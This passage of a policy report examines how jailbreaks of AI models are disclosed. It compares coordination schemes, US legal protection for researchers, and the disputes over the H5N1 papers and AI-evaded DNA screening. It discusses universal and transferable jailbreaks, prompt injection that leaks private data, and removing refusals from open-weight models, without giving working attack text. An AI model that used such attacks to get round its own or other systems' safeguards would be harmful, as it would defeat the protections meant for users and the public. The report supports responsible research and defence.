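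| Scheme | Who submits | Who receives | Who sets the embargo | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Organisations the reporter picks | Nobody, unless a coordinator takes the case | Demonstration |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Researchers and users | The whole supply chain, then the public | The centre | Proposal |
| Clearing house | Researchers and users, after identity checks | Affected developers and governments, then the public | The clearing house | Proposal |
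| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Exchanges stay confidential | In use |

The Forum's channel is the only one in the table through which major developers already share jailbreaks regularly. Its narrow membership probably helps, since six companies with lawyers and a signed agreement are less likely to leak than 40 unconnected recipients. But outside researchers can't submit anything to it, and the Forum doesn't publish figures on how much its members share, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want made public. The Forum says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements, which is plausible but impossible to check.

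The Forum's membership also doesn't cover every company that a transferable attack can affect. Five of the eight companies in CERT/CC's second note are members, but DeepSeek, Mistral AI and the developer of Grok aren't. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, isn't a member either. Companies outside the Forum may need the warnings most if their safeguards are weaker. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. Until it does, a researcher who tells OpenAI about an attack can't assume that the warning will reach non-members, or even every member, since the agreement is voluntary.

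### How one evaluator decides whom to tell

Organisations that test many models need disclosure rules before a clearing house exists. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. The policy divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and fixable by a specific and feasible technical change. The definition covers ordinary security flaws and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception and bad responses to users in mental distress.

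Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort to fix it. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to give any advance notice. Keeping these flaws secret often has little value. For example, knowing that a chatbot is manipulative helps a parent who is choosing one for a child, but is of little use to an attacker.

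Under its policy, Transluce may also give details of a security vulnerability to other developers and to companies that host the affected systems if the vulnerability seems likely to transfer. That is more than most developers' programmes allow, but Transluce decides whether to do it. The policy also allows a confidentiality agreement to override Transluce's normal practice. An evaluator that signs one developer's strict agreement to get deeper access could therefore lose the freedom to warn other developers, so it should ask for an exception before signing.

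The policy fits open-weight models less well. Transluce lists a universal jailbreak as an example of a security vulnerability, but its definition requires a feasible fix, and released copies of an open-weight model have none. An exception for hazardous information partly addresses this. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially if nobody can feasibly patch the flaw, and may give developers and hosts more detail than it gives the public. This appears to conflict with FAR.AI's policy of sharing unpatchable flaws with the wider community, but the two are compatible if the public learns that a safeguard fails and how badly, while the dangerous details stay private.

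### Who is affected when the weights are public?

For software, Manion recommended notifying those affected in supply-chain order. The vendor that wrote the faulty component hears first because everyone else is waiting for its fix. Companies that build the component into their products hear next. In rare cases, operators of critical services also hear before the public.

Open-weight models have a similar chain. The original developer releases the weights, hosts run them for customers, and other companies fine-tune them into new models. But fixes aren't passed down it. Each host and each maker of a derived model has to protect its own service, so the usual reason for giving the developer a head start is weak. A researcher who reports a jailbreak of an open-weight model to its developer should tell the model's largest hosts on the same day, along with any closed-model developers whose systems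 the jailbreak has also worked against.

Makers of derived models are harder to notify because nobody has a complete list of them. A website that distributes models could alert people who have published derived versions there, but not a company that fine-tuned a copy privately. FLARE-AI doesn't solve this either, because Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work.

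If the sum above is roughly right, most of these makers are also too small to justify the risk of telling them early. They could instead hear a few days before publication, when a leak would do less damage, as Linux distributors did with curl. Makers nobody can identify will get only the public announcement, so it should include the name of the base model and the kind of safeguard to add.

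## Are researchers who test these attacks legally protected?

US law probably doesn't treat an ordinary jailbreak as hacking, but no federal statute specifically protects people who test AI models. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to five companies also reveals to each that somebody has probably broken its terms of use, and a company can close a researcher's account without going to court. Work on open-weight models carries much less risk, which affects what researchers choose to test.

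### A private copy and a company's service

A university group that runs a gradient attack on gpt-oss-120b on its own machines isn't using anyone else's computer, so the main legal constraint is the model's licence. OpenAI released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people run and alter it for almost any purpose. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 is stricter and forbids intentionally circumventing safety measures. Read literally, that rules out a good deal of attack research, though Meta can hardly enforce the rule on downloaded copies.

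To test whether the attack transfers to a closed model, the group needs an account and has to accept the developer's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and allowed the companies to close accounts or sue. The paper also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. It gave no refunds, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and it blocked the payment cards and email addresses of banned users. A laboratory that loses its account may also lose access for its other work.

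Researchers have less freedom if an open-weight model is too large to run on their own machines. Anyone who tests Kimi K3 through a hosting provider has to follow the provider's terms, much as they would with a closed model.

According to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, most attack research in early 2024 used either Meta's downloadable models, where nobody could ban the researcher, or OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. They based this on their own experience and conversations with colleagues, so their sample left out researchers the risk had deterred completely. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that less established researchers worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

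Many people do test closed models, as the transfer studies from 2026 show. Uncertainty about how companies will react probably has more effect on which attacks they try. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers choosing milder attacks for this reason, and Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of their commercial tests partly to avoid bans. As a result, there is less evidence about whether attacks transfer for the most harmful requests.

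### Is a jailbreak hacking?

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and it allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access, almost anyone who jailbreaks a commercial model would be at legal risk.

The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. The Court ruled six to three that he hadn't violated the CFAA. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and the gate was up for Van Buren because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose.

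Someone with a valid ChatGPT account may type text and read the reply, so the gate seems to be up even if the text is a jailbreak. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can, and a developer could argue that its filter is such a barrier. In early 2024, when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims in the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. Although OpenAI was defending itself against a company rather than suing a safety researcher, the allegation would do little to reassure researchers.

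The risk is higher for a researcher who opens a new account after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had acted without authorisation by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Using a prompt injection that exposes other customers' private data is riskier still, because the account was never meant to give the researcher access to that data.

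In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, when the researcher uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing or states from applying their own computer-crime laws. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that the policy may not cover all AI research either (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026). A test of whether a model discriminates, for example, may not concern a security flaw at all. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* (Cohen and Sherrets) reports that HackerOne has urged the department to extend the policy to AI research.

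### The Copyright Office's refusal

Another federal law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the exemption might reach disc players with AI features.

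The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption because Section 1201 didn't appear to be causing the problem. Researchers had complained about account requirements, usage limits and safeguards on online services. The Office concluded that the companies' control of those services and enforcement of their terms held the research back. It also doubted that getting past a chatbot's safeguards gives someone access to a copyrighted work, since users of an online service may never reach the model itself. Supporters of the exemption cited studies of open-weight models such as Llama 2 but identified no case in which the law had hindered that work.

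The refusal of a proposed exemption for AI security research became final in October 2024. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Some supporters welcomed the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the decision confirms that using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban and getting around usage limits don't by themselves violate Section 1201. That would help a researcher who receives a legal threat, though the Office's view doesn't bind a court the way an exemption would. It also doesn't protect against claims under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

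| What the researcher does | Contract | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks their own copy of an open-weight model | Depends on the licence | Nobody else's computer involved | No reported problem |
| Sends a jailbreak from a valid account | Usually breaks the terms | Probably lawful, but unsettled | Probably doesn't apply |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually breaks the terms | Riskier | Probably doesn't apply |
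| Uses prompt injection to read other people's data | Breaks the terms | Clearest risk | Probably doesn't apply |

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun considering the next round of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for evidence supporting new exemptions and 22 February 2027 for evidence opposing them. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until 2030. A new exemption for AI research would still leave researchers exposed to bans, which the Office identified as their main difficulty.

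### State and foreign laws

Recent US state laws on advanced AI focus on developers. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten bills from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

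Disclose.io argues that a legal duty to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks gives a developer one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests. The laws concern disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and ordinary security research falls far below them. But a developer has to write a general plan for preventing such disasters, and its filters may then block harmless work as well. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and companies were refusing ambiguous requests before the bills existed. Disclose.io was mainly concerned with people who use a leading model to test other software, but the same incentive could plausibly make a developer quicker to ban someone who is testing jailbreaks on the model itself.

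Connecticut's law has the most helpful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given, so a test that the owner has approved doesn't count as one. But most people who test a closed model's safeguards don't have the owner's permission.

Some European countries protect good-faith security research directly. Belgium has done so since 2023. Its current law protects researchers who act without intent to harm, do no more than necessary, and report a flaw to the responsible organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours. They also need the centre's agreement before publishing. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025.

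These laws would more clearly protect a researcher who tests a prompt injection that leaks private data than one who tests a jailbreak, because a jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability. Belgian criminal law also doesn't oblige an American company to keep a researcher's account open.

### What a company can promise

The greatest practical risk comes from companies' own terms, so companies can voluntarily remove much of it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that companies make two kinds of promise.

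Under a *legal safe harbour*, the company agrees not to sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their testing as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under Section 1201, and waives any conflicting terms of use. If someone else takes legal action, the company helps make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The company must not be the only judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves in early 2024. The promise covers only that company's civil claims. It can't prevent a prosecution, and in some countries getting a model to produce certain kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose.

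Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company also makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It can ask universities or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance, or it can offer suspended researchers a transparent appeals process and restore accounts that it closed wrongly. Meta set a precedent for advance approval when it used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. For AI models, each approved institution could have its own access key and be responsible for any misuse of it.

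The 2025 follow-up, which also proposed the Disclosure Coordination Center, includes legal language for developers to adopt. Longpre and Appel summarise this as a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's testing rules, so a researcher wouldn't have to prove good intentions first. The follow-up also recommends protection against punitive account bans, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025).

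HackerOne (2026) turned the idea into a standard statement in January, which companies can add to the reporting programmes they run on its platform. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says the statement covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. If a company and a researcher disagree about whether the researcher acted in good faith, they should look to common practice rather than let the company decide, and the company can't withdraw protection afterwards. Research for extortion doesn't qualify. CyberScoop reports that companies that adopt the statement also promise to support researchers against claims by third parties.

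Adopting the HackerOne statement doesn't change which products or systems a company's programme covers. The guidance describes protection from legal action but not from losing an account, so it is closer to the legal safe harbour than to the technical one.

### Which developers have promised it?

Developers have been slow to adopt broad protection. OpenAI went furthest in 2024, when it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. The researchers thought the safe harbour's exact scope was still unclear. The safe harbours at Anthropic and Meta covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

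HackerOne's AI safe harbour statement gives developers an easy way to protect researchers, but CyberScoop's report of its launch names no AI developer that had adopted it. New HackerOne programmes include its older safe harbour for ordinary software by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI one. IBM, which also releases open-weight models, has a safe harbour that protects people investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025), but that wording might not cover jailbreaks.

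Existing policies can also suit software better than AI models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expected researchers to do only the minimum needed to show that a vulnerability probably exists. One demonstration may be enough for a memory overflow, but a researcher has to send many harmful requests to show that a jailbreak is universal, and repeat them to measure its success rate. A safe harbour for this work should therefore specify how much testing it allows.

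One company's promise not to sue doesn't bind another. A researcher whose attack works on models from five developers needs a promise from each, and a coordinator who forwards the report might expose the researcher to a lawsuit from a company that has made no such promise. GitHub, a platform for sharing code, addresses this by passing the substance of a report to an affected third party only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to sue. Transluce already puts some pressure on developers to offer a safe harbour by refusing advance notice to those that don't.

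### Would protection help attackers?

The risk that attackers would claim to be researchers is a weak objection to a legal safe harbour. Attackers seldom wait for a company's permission anyway, and protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to plan a crime, demanded money for keeping it quiet, or did research that was already illegal would have no protection.

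The objection is stronger against a technical safe harbour. When a user repeatedly asks about nerve agents, a company can't wait for a court to determine their intent, and Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty. Vetting researchers in advance helps, but it favours people at well-known institutions, and many jailbreaks come from hobbyists. Letting users appeal a suspension is fairer to hobbyists, though they may lose weeks of work while they wait.

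A sensible compromise would be for the company to let vetted researchers keep their accounts but leave all the usual filters in place. An impostor who got through the vetting would gain more time to attack the filters but no direct access to an unprotected model. The company could reserve weaker filters for a few people under closer supervision.

Developers may also fear that protected researchers will send them more reports than they can handle. Some increase is likely, and desirable if the reports are good. But a safe harbour doesn't oblige a company to pay for every report, so it should attract fewer careless submissions than a bounty would. The company can still reject poor reports without threatening the researchers who sent them.

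### Should protection depend on an embargo?

The 2024 proposal would protect researchers only if they report promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* says that research would lose its protection if researchers didn't take reasonable steps towards responsible disclosure. This is fair when the company can fix the flaw, because it gives up its right to sue in return for time to protect its users. The Hacking Policy Council likewise wants companies to have time to respond and researchers to be free from retaliation.

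HackerOne also expects researchers to disclose ethically, but it argues against making protection depend on accepting a company's terms when submitting a report. That would leave it unclear whether the researcher's earlier testing was protected. The Justice Department's definition of good faith requires researchers to use their results mainly to promote security or safety, but it doesn't include a waiting period.

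Researchers also can't easily agree on a period with a company that sends only an automated reply, as SpaceXAI did to Barton-Cooper. The company's policy should therefore set the period in advance and allow researchers to warn other affected developers before it ends.

An embargo condition could also discourage the tests that developers most need. A group that attacks only its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't need a safe harbour from any closed-model developer, so it can publish whenever it likes. If the group also tests the attack on GPT-5.6, it may break OpenAI's terms, and would then need OpenAI's safe harbour and have to accept the embargo. The more careful group therefore takes on a legal risk and a delay that it could have avoided.

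Developers could reduce this problem by protecting good-faith testing regardless of what the researcher later publishes, and by limiting the embargo to details of the attack on their own service. A researcher who broke the embargo might lose a bounty or future access, but wouldn't face a lawsuit over the original test. Developers would have less control over publication, but they would be more likely to learn that an attack built on someone else's model also works on theirs.

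## What do the life-sciences publication disputes show?

An embargo on an AI attack usually depends on an agreement between a researcher and a company. In the life sciences, governments have also tried to control what researchers publish, and the US government now concentrates on what they study. The best-known dispute, over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012, ended with both papers in print, partly because nobody could set up a way to share the details only with scientists who needed them. Researchers who found a gap in DNA screening in 2023 did limit the details they released, but their case was easier because software makers could fix the flaw.

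### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By early 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, and nearly 60% of those patients had died, though mild cases probably went uncounted. The virus didn't spread easily from person to person. With money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each investigated whether it could. Both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

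The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main findings without key details. The board was concerned that someone could use the data to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait while the government looked for a way to give the details to scientists with a good reason to see them.

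In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. Participants at a WHO meeting in February, mostly flu experts, favoured full publication after a delay. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. According to NIH (2012), the board took into account clarifications in the manuscripts, the views of flu biologists, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Fouchier had made clear, for instance, that his virus didn't kill ferrets that caught it through the air. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that Kawaoka's virus hadn't killed any ferrets either.

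NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revision. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. The US health secretary accepted the recommendations in April.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he still needed an export licence to send the revised paper to *Science* in Washington, because European rules on exporting technology with military uses covered his methods. He eventually applied under protest and got the licence within days. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper needs a licence.

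The two papers came out in May and June 2012 (CIDRAP, *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*). The researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted about a year.

### The arguments over the details

The case for withholding rested on the risk of accidents as well as terrorism. Butler and Ledford (2012), in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*, report that the board feared publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. Well-meaning readers could therefore add to the danger. With a virus that might kill millions, even a small increase in that risk could outweigh considerable scientific benefit.

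Supporters of publication thought that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, and that other laboratories could test vaccines against them. They also worried about the precedent. A critic quoted by Zimmer, in *should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, said that a scientific paper exists so that others can repeat the work. The critic added that nobody could conclude from ferrets that the mutations would affect transmission among people, so the finding enabled only more experiments.

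That last argument also undermines the case for surveillance, because health officials have less reason to look for the mutations if they may matter little in people. The argument about replication is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the finding applies to humans.

The attempt at secrecy also came late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers and editors already had the manuscripts. Withholding the methods might still have slowed someone trying to repeat the experiment, but it was already public knowledge that the experiment could work.

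### Why nobody could limit the distribution

The board's original recommendation assumed that somebody would build a system for sharing the missing details. Whoever built it would have had to decide which scientists qualified, check who they were, and stop them from passing the details on. The WHO meeting concluded that nobody could do this quickly, given the national and international issues involved.

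Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a particular claim to the details because they had supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories and, in 2011, had agreed to a WHO framework for sharing samples in return for benefits. National Academies' *Official Statements* lists a statement from 30 December 2011 in which the WHO warned that the new research could undermine that framework. The administrators of a system run from Washington would have had to decide whether health officials in Indonesia, for example, could read about a virus that was killing people there.

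US law offered few options between classifying research and leaving it open. If the government held the details without classifying them, somebody might obtain them under freedom-of-information law, and sending them abroad could raise export-control questions. So in March the board had to choose largely between publishing in full and not publishing. It voted for publication but said that better ways of communicating such research were urgently needed.

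### Mousepox and horsepox

Two other disputes concerned relatives of the smallpox virus. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the result suggested that someone might be able to make a smallpox virus that overcame the human vaccine. The researchers published partly to warn people, and defenders who relied on stockpiled vaccine had good reason to want that warning. But it was hard to explain the result without also indicating how to reproduce it.

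The warning was easier to separate from the instructions in the horsepox case. In 2018, a University of Alberta group described how it had built horsepox virus, thought to be extinct in nature, from mail-order DNA. The group hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

David Evans, who led the work, told a WHO committee about it in November 2016, more than a year before the paper appeared. The committee didn't need the laboratory methods to consider what the work meant for smallpox. The general warning wasn't entirely new either. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about made-to-order viruses to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. The 2018 paper therefore gave defenders less new information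 than it gave someone who wanted to copy the method, although vaccine researchers could use the method too.

### From reviewing papers to reviewing proposals

The viruses already existed when the NSABB saw the flu papers. A committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink had listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began in its 2004 report for the US National Academies, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee largely trusted scientists and journals to handle publication. The government created the NSABB in response to the report, but for years the government had no general system for reviewing projects in advance.

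Later policies moved the check to an earlier stage. Several cover "dual-use" research, whose results could be used for harm as well as good, or "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties.

| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Had federal agencies review their projects for seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins |
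| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Pandemic-pathogen framework | Ended the pause and had the health department review such projects before funding them |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Brought the existing rules together and covered more experiments |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended "dangerous" gain-of-function projects and ordered a new policy |
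| July 2026 | Current policy | Bars federal funding for research with any of seven outcomes, if serious harm could follow |

The government issued the first of these policies on the day the NSABB reconvened over the flu papers. The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He was mainly disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects the government reviewed.

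Reviewing proposals can miss dangerous results that nobody expected. A committee reading the mousepox group's plans would probably have seen a project on pest control. The 2026 policy partly addresses this by requiring researchers to halt work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research and to report it within 24 hours.

### US policy in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced the 2012, 2017 and 2024 policies. It bars seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban applies only if the outcome could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The two ferret studies would very probably fall under the ban.

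A researcher who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project falls within the definition. If it might, the researcher's institution analyses the risks, and a new federal review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy is much less strict with journals. Its guidance is that journals should consider setting up review procedures for this kind of research, and that editors could consider a stricter review than usual. But the government can also influence publication through grants. A researcher's risk plan may include restrictions on sharing information and a promise to tell a journal about the risks before submitting the paper, so limits on publication could be in place before there are any results.

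NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists disagree about what it prohibits. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

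The early effects give critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Agencies had until 17 November to explain how they would apply the policy. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the NIH guidance as pending and the projects as paused.

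The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The rules do apply once someone proposes to make such an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor work that combines AI and biology. An AI jailbreak study is thus outside the ban, even if the jailbreak gets a model to answer questions about viruses.

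### A flaw in DNA screening

The biological case closest to a software vulnerability disclosure began in October 2023. Companies that make DNA to order usually check each order against known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to redesign the genetic code for the poison ricin and sent the results to four DNA companies. Virtually all the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. When the three took a paper on the work to a workshop, the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council told them, "You probably don't want to distribute" it.

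*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team handled a weakness in DNA screening software. The team kept the weakness private and brought in makers of the software, DNA companies and government officials, an approach borrowed from the emergency teams that handle software flaws. They then used open-source design software to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The tools couldn't detect the variants reliably, so the team developed patches and got them into use. They report that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the natural protein, with the updated tools catching about 97% of them on average.

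The team didn't make the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a computer's prediction. The 97% could therefore overstate or understate how well the tools would stop a real attempt. The tools also missed some variants. In a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert raised the harder future problem of predicting harmful proteins that don't resemble anything in a database. AI filters have a similar difficulty with completely new kinds of attack.

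*Science* published the study in October 2025, two years after the discovery, without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds that material. It divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be, and applicants for access must explain who they are and what they plan to do. Approved users sign an agreement that can include confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if it becomes less sensitive. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the system running.

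IBBIS thus does much of what participants in the WHO's 2012 meeting thought would take too long to arrange. Its task was easier because the screening companies already had the patches, and fewer people urgently needed the data than needed to know about a pandemic virus. However, an outside scientist who wants to check the full results depends on an organisation the study's own team chose.

The patches help only where suppliers use them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Publishing a list of the weakest suppliers would help attackers choose where to order. Similarly, FAR.AI's leaderboard, which estimates how cheaply an attacker can break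 each AI company's safeguards, puts pressure on those companies but also helps attackers choose a model.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules requiring federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders with government-verified software. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the rules don't cover private buyers and don't take full effect until October 2027. The policy was 15 months late. In June, Senator Jon Ossoff had sent the White House a letter that cited the study by Wittmann and colleagues, asked what had happened to the policy, and gave officials until 17 July to reply (Ossoff, 2026).

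Some laboratories can avoid suppliers by printing DNA on their own machines. James Diggans, a co-author of the study, argues in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) for several layers of control, including checks on who buys the machines. The new US rules go further and require a machine to block any job that verified software hasn't approved. Nobody can impose such a control on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

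### How AI attacks compare

The cases differ from one another at least as much as they differ from AI attacks.

| Finding | Is there a fix? | Skill needed for misuse | Worst outcome | Who could limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | No quick one | Trained virologists and a suitable laboratory | A pandemic | Authors, journals and, through export rules, the Dutch government |
| DNA-screening study | Software update | Laboratory skills, after the order gets through | Release of a dangerous toxin or pathogen | The research team and the journal |
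| Jailbreak text for a closed model | Usually a filter | Almost none to use the text | Depends on what the model can add | The researcher, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Attack method for an open-weight model | None for released copies | Some programming, or an AI agent that can do it | Depends on what the model can add | The researcher |

The flu papers and the DNA study differ mostly because only the DNA problem had a fix. Wittmann and colleagues could wait for it and then publish their main result. Waiting to publish the flu papers could have given governments time to improve vaccines, but nobody could have named a date when the danger would be over. A jailbreak of a closed model is much closer to the DNA case. An attack on released open-weight copies looks more like the flu papers, except that secrecy protects less when people can already remove the refusals through training.

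Withholding details works best when they would have saved an attacker most of the work. Someone with Fouchier's complete methods still needed a laboratory and years of training, while someone with a working jailbreak text only needs to paste it. A researcher can therefore prevent more misuse by leaving out the text than a virologist can by leaving out a few steps, if the text is hard to regenerate. An attacker may still need skill to carry out what the model explains, and that is often the harder part. AI is likely to reduce the skill needed in biology too, which makes the 2012 argument that only experts could use the flu papers less reassuring today.

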